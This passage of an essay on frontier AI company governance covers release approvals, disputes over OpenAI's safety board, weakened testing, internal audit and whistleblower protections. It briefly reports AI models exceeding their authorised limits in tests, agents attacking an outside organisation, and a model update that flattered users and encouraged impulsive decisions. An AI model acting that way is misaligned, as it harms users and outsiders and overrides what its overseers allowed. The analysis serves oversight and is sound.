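OpenAI sets out the details of who approves a deployment in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the advisory group can't veto it. The first edition, from 2023, stated that leadership could decide without the group, so that the group couldn't block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports.

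OpenAI has a weaker check before the decision than Anthropic does, because no second officer has to sign. Its check afterwards is clearer, since the framework expressly lets the board overrule the chief executive. How useful that power is depends on what the committee knows, so it would help if the advisory group sent its recommendation to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. He could not then soften it before the committee saw it.

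The two companies also differ on who can change the rules. At OpenAI, several officers and the executive leadership can propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", which doesn't require its approval, and publishes them within 30 days. For the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, also oversees the risks. The framework doesn't specify whether that board could stop a release the parent company wanted.

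### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. An internal governance body reviews the case before an external launch. The company's February 2025 framework gave its AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

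Meta's February 2025 framework gives release decisions to senior decision-makers, who consider assessments by internal and external researchers. Meta wrote that it would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not describe a separate person who must approve a launch.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
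|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Internal experts, with staff criticism | Chief executive and RSO | Not stated | Board and LTBT, after approval |
| Anthropic, if competitors' risks matter greatly | The same | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT | Board or LTBT, by withholding approval | All of them, before the decision |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board | Safety and Security Committee |
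| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance body | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Internal and external researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A company's board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't say so, so "Not stated" doesn't mean that nobody has the power. But directors can only overrule decisions they know about, and some of OpenAI's former directors say they often didn't know there was a decision to overrule.

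### The dispute over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Former OpenAI directors and executives have claimed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, misstated what the safety board had approved or needed to review. Some repeated or added to their claims under oath in 2026, in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.

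The most specific sworn claim comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Ratnam (2026) adds in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's.

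The journalist Keach Hagey had described the same episode in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Hagey also reported that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

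In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner made the broader claim that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, leaving directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. McCauley also described resistance to oversight and concerns raised by OpenAI's own senior leaders.

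A third former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony concerns notice to the directors, not review by the Deployment Safety Board.

Altman rejects the general accusation. After Toner's interview, he said publicly that he significantly disagreed with her recollection of events. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Molo cited former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked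 him to point to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. Neither report includes a reply about the lawyers and the safety board. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to what they considered unsubstantiated accusations. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

OpenAI also relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of its new board commissioned after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's chair,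 Bret Taylor, cited these findings in reply to Toner.

WilmerHale's findings and Toner's claims can both be true. Directors may stop trusting what an executive tells them about safety procedures without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The public summary doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, so it neither confirms nor refutes Murati's account.

The parties don't dispute that OpenAI had a review board, that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them, or that he returned within days. The parties disagree about his honesty. The public evidence doesn't establish what the lawyers told Altman, or whether he lied or misunderstood them. It also leaves some doubt about whether GPT-4 Turbo missed its review. Molo contended that it had, but in Piedmont Exedra's account, he put this to a paid expert as an assumption. Murati's reported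 testimony is about what Altman told her, not what happened to the model.

Most of the witnesses had reason to be biased. Murati runs a competing AI company, McCauley was on the losing side in 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati's evidence is harder to dismiss as hostility, because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman's statement to Murati was true.

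Molo's expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a board should not tolerate a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sound rule for internal control whether or not Altman made such a statement, because directors who overlook a false report when nothing went wrong will have no reason to trust the next one.

Murati says she discovered the discrepancy by asking the lawyer directly. A company could easily make this check routine by accepting an exemption only if the lawyer who granted it sends the reasons in writing to the review board. The executive who wants the exemption would then have no part in reporting it, and the check would expose honest misunderstandings as quickly as lies.

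### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Because of test results, OpenAI held back a product that it had announced or prepared for and had commercial reasons to launch. The decision is evidence that release testing at AI companies is not only for show. Other companies may find it easier to hold back a product for the same reason.

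It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's approvals would stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. In the payment example, a clerk who decides not to request a doubtful payment hasn't tested the manager's power to refuse it. OpenAI's leadership also had strong reasons to be cautious. Customers would soon have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions, and only two months earlier the company had disclosed that its agents had attacked an outside organisation. An executive who uses a model privately to gain power doesn't face the same exposure.

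A dated record of the decision would be more informative because it would show who decided first. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay while leadership still favoured the launch, and leadership then agreed to it, the group's advice had some influence. If leadership decided first, the case shows good judgement by the people in charge, which is valuable but may be lost when they leave. If OpenAI eventually releases the model, directors should ask whether it now passes the same tests or the company has changed them.

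### Changing the threshold

An approval can become meaningless even if everybody signs. The company can make the test easier, allow less time for it, or classify the launch as something that doesn't need full review. The company often has good reasons for these changes.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that can automate AI research shows how hard the reasons for a release decision can be to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy, and it revised the new threshold in April and July.

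Under the July wording, AI progress crosses the threshold if its pace has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, plausibly because of AI itself. Anthropic clarified that a large research speedup from AI would not count if other factors slowed research by as much. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define. But Anthropic takes on extra duties when a model crosses the threshold, including outside review of some reports, so a narrower definition can also postpone them.

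In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models that needed the level below. It considered the commitment unnecessarily complex because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct stages. Two months later, it launched its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. The old commitment would have required it to define the tests for the next level by then. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether this deadline influenced the decision to drop the commitment.

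OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion among the dangers to be tested against thresholds before a release, but the April 2025 edition dropped it. OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation in its governance framework but calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it. The company believes monitoring after release is the better remedy. That may be right for influence campaigns by customers, but it means a model can't fail a release test for being too good at manipulation.

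Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each new version of its policy, which lets outsiders compare the wording. A company that changes a threshold could also judge any model already in testing by both the old threshold and the new one. If the model passes only the new one, the board should hear why before the launch.

### Shortening or weakening the tests

The best-known complaint about rushed testing concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. That July, employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had pressed its safety team to finish testing in time for a launch date already set. One person involved said the team completed the tests in a single week but was squeezed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

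A shortened test can produce the same report as a full one. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once in every thousand attempts, and testers can make 500 attempts a week. They have about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in six weeks, but only about a 39% chance in one week. If they see nothing, the chief executive will read in either case that the tests found no dangerous behaviour. The approvers therefore need to know how many attempts the testers made and how many they had planned.

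Testing can also be weak even when it is given enough time. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. For instance, testers had not always let the model try several times and keep its best answer, or had not asked it to reason step by step. These omissions can make a model look less capable than it is and keep it below a threshold. Anthropic judged the risk low and had disclosed the gaps in its internal report.

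The same review found that one round of tests finished three days after the required three-month interval. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Its explanation for the delay is reasonable, but a model that improves quickly can now change more before the next full assessment.

Approvals are also a weaker check when fewer people are there to object. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified at the Musk trial that the company had dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI offered the staff a chance to find other jobs at the company. It may have had sound organisational reasons for dissolving the teams, and other teams continued to test models. Still, a draft assessment may draw no critical comments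 either because it is good or because its likely critics have left.

### Calling it a minor update

Companies can't put every small correction through a full review, because the reviewers would have no time for serious cases. So OpenAI allows lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs further safeguards or a new report. An executive in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe a large change as an update.

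OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows that a company can wrongly label an update as minor even without bad intent. OpenAI expected a subtle change and didn't announce it in advance. Automated tests and a small trial with users went well, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway. The model then flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after the launch. In its published account, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

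The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its new models. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Giving a public reason was better than giving none, because outsiders could dispute it, but OpenAI had still made the classification itself.

Someone outside the product team could decide which review a change needs, so that changes are labeled accurately. That person should compare the new version with the last one that had a full review. If they compare it only with the previous version, ten small updates could add up to a large change that nobody has properly assessed.

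### Calling it a trial or internal use

Executives can also avoid release approval by calling a release something else, such as a test. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first disputed his account and later confirmed it. The test was small, but its users were members of the public, and a joint board can't protect them if one partner treats a trial as exempt from review.

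Written procedures are even thinner for models used by a company's own staff. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal use in only some cases, and then to the risk that a model will evade human oversight, which is different from the risk that an executive will direct a model to help him gain power. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Its next Risk Report, which may come after staff have used the model for months, should then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

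Early internal use can uncover problems that a laboratory test would miss. But an executive who wants a powerful model for himself might need only the six weeks or so that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement, and he might never ask for a public release.

A company could therefore require the same signatures when a model first becomes available outside the team testing it, and again when anyone wants to use it without its normal safeguards. The approval could be brief and expire after a few weeks. If the company cancelled the public launch, internal access would end unless the approvers renewed it.

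## Internal audit and confidential reporting

If an executive evades a release approval, an internal auditor might find that a signature is missing, or an employee who saw what happened might report it. Either way, the information has to reach the board by a route the executive can't block.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divides the people who deal with risk in an organisation into three groups, or "lines". Operational managers run the controls. Risk and compliance specialists advise those managers and monitor their work. Internal auditors test what both groups do and report to the board.

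At an AI company, security engineers would run the controls on access to model weights. A risk team would check that the rules were strict enough and that exceptions weren't becoming routine. Auditors would compare the access records with the rules and ask whether the risk team had noticed any problems. Only the auditors have a reporting line designed to bypass the chief executive, who manages both the engineers and the risk team.

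Companies often combine some of these jobs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer who approves releases also oversees the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. One well-informed officer may work faster than three separate ones, but could have to examine a complaint about a release he or she approved.

### Who controls the head of audit

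Internal auditors are employees, so their independence depends largely on who controls the career of the head of audit. IIA standards expect the board to approve that person's appointment, removal and pay. If the chief executive decides these instead, the head of audit may never propose an audit of his conduct, even if he hasn't forbidden it, because she could lose her job or pay.

At an AI company, shares may compromise the head of audit more than a bonus would. Gomez, Buick and colleagues write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that auditors need insulation from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. If most of her wealth is in company stock, the head of audit gains from a successful launch even if the board sets her salary. The board could pay her mainly in cash, though she might then earn much less than the people she audits.

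The head of internal audit also needs regular access to the board. Directors should approve her annual plan and budget, because an executive who controls the plan can keep his own actions out of the audit. They should also meet her without executives present. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper reached the audit committee only by going around her boss. If she had been meeting the committee privately every quarter, she could have raised her doubts there without defying him.

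### What an AI company could audit

Gomez and colleagues work with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs an AI governance programme. They divide possible audits into audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance, and rate the drawbacks of each type.

| Audit of | Examples | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
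| The model | Dangerous capabilities, filters, refusals | Fast | High | High |
| Systems | Weight protection, access controls, logging | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release gates, override controls | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a company could afford to audit its executives, because the most relevant controls fall in the two cheaper categories. Auditors can check who approved a release, or who set aside a rule, by reading documents and interviewing people. They need to audit the model mainly to look for changes to it, such as a secret loyalty.

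A governance audit alone can be misleading, however. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known software flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017. At an AI company, the minutes may record an orderly vote to restrict access to a model while the chief executive's old account still works, so somebody has to test the account.

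The claim that governance findings go out of date slowly also looks doubtful for AI companies. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026. An auditor who finished a review in March could have found by summer that the company had changed the rules she tested.

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. More frequent full audits would take a lot of time from safety and engineering teams, so Gomez and colleagues suggest adding automatic checks of system controls and unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks. One trigger they propose for these reviews is a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-off.

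### Who does the work and what they see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. Its own auditors know how the company works and can examine sensitive material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may not trust a company's audit of itself. An outside firm can start quickly and appears more independent, but it may hesitate to criticise a client that buys its consulting services, and the company has to share more of its secrets with it.

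Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This seems right for executive risk too, provided the board hires the specialists. Otherwise, a chief executive who can't dismiss a specialist may still be able to decline to renew the specialist's contract.

Auditors should in principle be able to see everything they need. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and are fairly safe to share. Procedures and system documents show how the controls should work. To learn whether staff follow the procedures, auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages, which can be embarrassing as well as sensitive. Logs, test results and the weights are the most dangerous to expose. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend limiting the time and volume of access and monitoring the auditor's sessions. OpenAI used similar limits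 when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence. This can work well when the company is honest and the difficult questions are scientific, but it is much weaker against a dishonest executive. The people answering the questions may work for that executive, so auditors would need original records.

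Auditors can check executives' access to the weights from the list of people who opened them, without needing the weights themselves. That list would be much less useful to a thief than the weights, so security is a poor reason for an executive to withhold it. If an executive still manages to withhold it, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance, and why.

### Commitment 8 and current practice

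Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to divide up four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and giving the board or a similar body assurance that risk management is adequate. This division resembles the three lines model with the board added.

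A company can meet the commitment by assigning assurance to a head of internal audit, though Gomez and colleagues note that it has discretion over the structure. In the arrangement the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. An RSO who is also chief science officer would be a poor fit for that monitoring role, but Anthropic could give it to someone else.

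Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal audit teams that answer to board committees, but this doesn't show that the teams examine access to frontier models or approvals for their release. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at any frontier developer covered company-wide governance or compliance with its own safety framework. Most of the assurance concerned specific models or consisted of ordinary security certificates. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its safety policy, but the policy doesn't identify the reviewer or require the findings to go to the board.

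### An audit test for one quarter

Auditors could start with a fairly simple test. Each quarter, they would check every release and every exception to the weight-access rules against the approvals it required.

Auditors should take the exceptions from the access system's own logs and the releases from the servers, which can record the fingerprint of each model in use, because the file of approvals won't include an action that nobody approved. For each item, they would check that the right people approved it beforehand, that none of those people worked for the person asking, and that the action stayed within the approved purpose and end date.

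Suppose a company had 46 exceptions and nine releases in the quarter, and the auditors found the following.

| Items | Finding | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Approvals complete | Board committee, in a summary |
| 2 exceptions | Engineers gave no written reason | Head of security |
| 1 exception | Engineer repaired a fault at night and got approval two hours later | Head of security |
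| 1 exception | Chief executive had access with no end date, approved by his deputy | Independent directors |
| 1 release | Head of product called a new model a minor update, so it missed full review | Independent directors |

Auditors usually show a draft finding to the managers concerned, who can then correct mistakes. When an executive is involved, the auditors should first send the original records to the independent directors, then let the executive respond, since there may well be an innocent explanation. This rule should apply automatically whenever an executive requested, approved or ordered the action.

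With only 55 items, it makes sense for the auditors to check them all. A random sample of ten would have a one-in-three chance of including either of the two that involved executives.

The auditors' quarterly test of weight access and release approvals depends on complete logs. An executive who had logging switched off would leave no exception to find, so the auditors should also compare the logs with records that his staff can't edit, such as the cloud provider's count of files read. Auditors who test quarterly may also discover a stolen copy three months late, so the company could check weight access automatically every day and keep the quarterly review for releases. Neither check would catch an executive who obtained every approval and then used the model for something the approvals didn't cover. The directors may depend on an employee who saw the misuse to report it.

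### How a report travels at Anthropic

Anthropic has a policy for staff who suspect that someone has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed the version Anthropic published in December 2025. AIWI noted that the policy does not cover all misconduct or illegal conduct. Anthropic said it handled such conduct under other policies that were not yet public. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff an updated version that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

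If an engineer learns that a model went into wide internal use without the required risk assessment, she can ask about it informally or submit a report, either under her name or anonymously. In the version AIWI reviewed, anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool.

She can then choose among recipients who include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If her report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a Board member.

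Anthropic promises to investigate reported breaches promptly, correct any it confirms, and keep a record of each report and the findings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify who investigates, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "receiving and addressing" such reports.

The Board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If the company decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly, and it may tell the public. So if the investigator wrongly dismisses the engineer's report, the directors may not hear of it for three months, and may see only a line in a summary.

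### Reports about the chief executive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. Both the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the executive who doesn't report to the RSO may report to the chief executive. A cautious employee would have to check the reporting lines before deciding where to send a complaint.

A Board member who receives reports wouldn't necessarily be independent either. In 2024, an employee wrote that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, was the director who then handled reports that bypassed the RSO. Nobody has alleged that she mishandled a report, but an employee who wanted to report the chief executive could reasonably have looked for someone else to tell.

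The company could solve this problem in the reporting tool. Anyone filing a report would mark whether it concerned the chief executive, the RSO or a director. If it did, the tool would send the report only to an independent director and an outside lawyer chosen by that director, and no executive would have an account that could open it. The lawyer would investigate and report to the independent directors, even if she found nothing.

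### Sharing the full Risk Report

Employees can report a false statement only if they have seen it. Anthropic gives its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. The company wants readers of the full report to be able to object if the public version leaves out something important.

This is a useful check on an executive who wants to mislead outsiders. If each of the 200 readers independently had even a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a particular false statement, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would report it. But readers won't act independently, since each may assume that a colleague who knows more has already complained. Some false statements will also concern work that only five or six people understand.

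Anthropic doesn't specify who chooses the 200 readers. The group should include people from the teams whose work the report describes, and the board could add names of its own. Even a well-chosen group can judge only what is in the report. If the chief executive had been privately using a model without guardrails, the report might not mention it.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It covers suspected breaches of the law and of company policies generally, so it is broader than Anthropic's policy on noncompliance. Staff can use an anonymous hotline and keep their right to go to the authorities, and the company forbids retaliation. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs staff to the same policy if they think someone has broken the framework's rules. OpenAI promises to investigate and take proportionate action.

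Under OpenAI's framework, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. Anthropic's practice of sending out the full report is safer for an employee who may later complain anonymously, because at OpenAI her request for the summary could identify her.

### SB 53 and the accused officer

Company policies can change, and an employee may not trust a promise made by the person she wants to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, adds some legal protection by forbidding a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial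 danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute's transparency rules. She may report this to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate.

The largest developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, but they need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

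That exception removes the duty to give the report to an accused chief executive, but it doesn't expressly forbid the company from showing it to him. It also leaves the finance chief and the head of product on the distribution list, although both work for him. A company that wanted to protect the employee would keep the report from the chief executive's subordinates as well.

If an employee sues over retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and, if she wins, make the company pay her legal fees.

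The statute's limits matter particularly when the danger comes from an executive. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, this definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. An engineer who saw the chief executive planning such an attack might therefore be unable to rely on the statute's protection for reporting catastrophic risks.

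She would probably do better to report that the company had broken its own published safety framework or made a misleading statement about it. SB 53 makes both unlawful for the largest developers. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, not only a covered one, who reports a breach of SB 53 to the authorities. But this helps only if the framework contains a rule that the executive has broken. A specific rule on internal use would therefore protect employees who report him as well as guide the auditors.

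LawAI also finds it unclear which employees are covered. A broad reading might include someone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would mean little to a large developer, though a successful lawsuit could cost much more. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. Contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, so these protections exclude some of the people best placed to notice a problem.

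### The federal bill

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would prohibit employers from punishing staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, which would most benefit employees outside California. According to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would also protect former employees.

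The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the referral.

### What happens to employees who report fraud

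Research on financial fraud gives some idea of how much a company can rely on employees to report misconduct. In ACFE's 2024 survey of fraud examiners, tips exposed 43% of cases and internal audit exposed 14%. More than half of the tips came from employees. A company with a good audit team would still miss many cases if its employees were afraid to report them.

Many of the frauds in that survey were thefts by junior staff. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, which are closer to the case of a dishonest executive. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the auditors or the SEC did. No single group detected most of the frauds, so relying on employees alone would be unwise.

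The same paper shows why many employees keep quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. The figure probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary complaint, because it comes from frauds that became public and leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem.

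Surveys of ordinary workers give widely varying rates of retaliation for reporting misconduct. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, found that 44% of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figure was 79%. Such a large change in three years suggests that the rate depends heavily on circumstances or on what people count as retaliation, but even the lower figure would make a sensible person hesitate to report misconduct.

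Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of frauds in health care, where the government often pays people who expose false claims, and 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too. SB 53 does not offer a reward, so an AI company employee who reports a safety violation takes a serious risk and can receive at most her legal fees and compensation.

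Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known allegation of retaliation at an AI company. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that the company warned him after he sent the board a memo about weak security, and that it cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but other employees will have heard both and may draw their own conclusions.

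### Why witnesses may stay silent

Employees of AI companies often hold shares or options, which can be worth far more than a year's salary. A report that stops a launch may reduce their value, and an employee who loses her job may also lose any that haven't vested. Her colleagues own shares too, so they may resent her report even if they agree with it. In 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a phrase the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted.

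Exit agreements can silence people who no longer fear dismissal. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that it should not have been there. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Anthropic has since written into its policy that no such agreement may stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that the agreement exists.

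That protection covers criticism, but employees must still keep trade secrets. An employee might be free to say that the company's security is poor but not to publish the log that proves it. A company could reduce this difficulty by letting staff give confidential documents to a named outside lawyer or regulator.

Anonymity is also weak when few people know about the reported activity. If four people took part in an unusual training run and one of them reports it, the executive has only four suspects, and the details of the report may identify the reporter. An auditor can help by investigating as part of a routine review. If she reviews every training run that quarter, her questions about one of them don't reveal that anybody complained.

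This problem will get worse if AI agents do more of the work. A training run that now needs a dozen engineers might need two, and an executive could choose them for their loyalty. Between them, the agents would see everything, but in its January 2026 constitution Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic fears that its models would too often be wrong. This concern is fair because a single agent sees only part of the situation and someone could give it false evidence.

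Anthropic's constitution mentions that some models working inside the company can raise concerns through an internal channel. Because it matters who reads these concerns, a company could send an agent's concerns about senior officers to the same independent director who receives human reports, and have the auditors check that none went missing.

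## Boards, trusts and shareholder control

Directors need the power to act on reports about the chief executive. In most large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him by majority vote. The usefulness of that power depends on who chose the directors and whether the company could carry on without the chief executive.

### What a board can do

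A board's mildest power is to ask for information. Delaware law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are incorporated there, lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and they can go to court if management refuses. But directors won't request the results of a failed model test if they don't know the test happened. Private meetings with the head of internal audit can alert them to such problems.

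Directors can also block a release if they hear of it in time. A full board may meet only about every two months, while executives can decide on a launch within a week. A small standing committee can act faster, but it needs its own technical adviser who can read an evaluation and notice what is missing.

When an executive is under investigation, directors should choose the lawyers and pay them from the board's own budget. If the general counsel picks the firm, its lawyers may hope for more work from the executive they are investigating.

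A board can dismiss a chief executive with a single vote, but this is its hardest power to use successfully. It needs someone who can run the company immediately and an explanation that staff and investors will accept.

A board can use these powers well only if enough of its members are independent. Stock exchanges generally count directors as independent if they don't work for the company and have no relationship that would interfere with their judgement, but in practice an old friend of the chief executive may qualify.

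### Altman's dismissal and return

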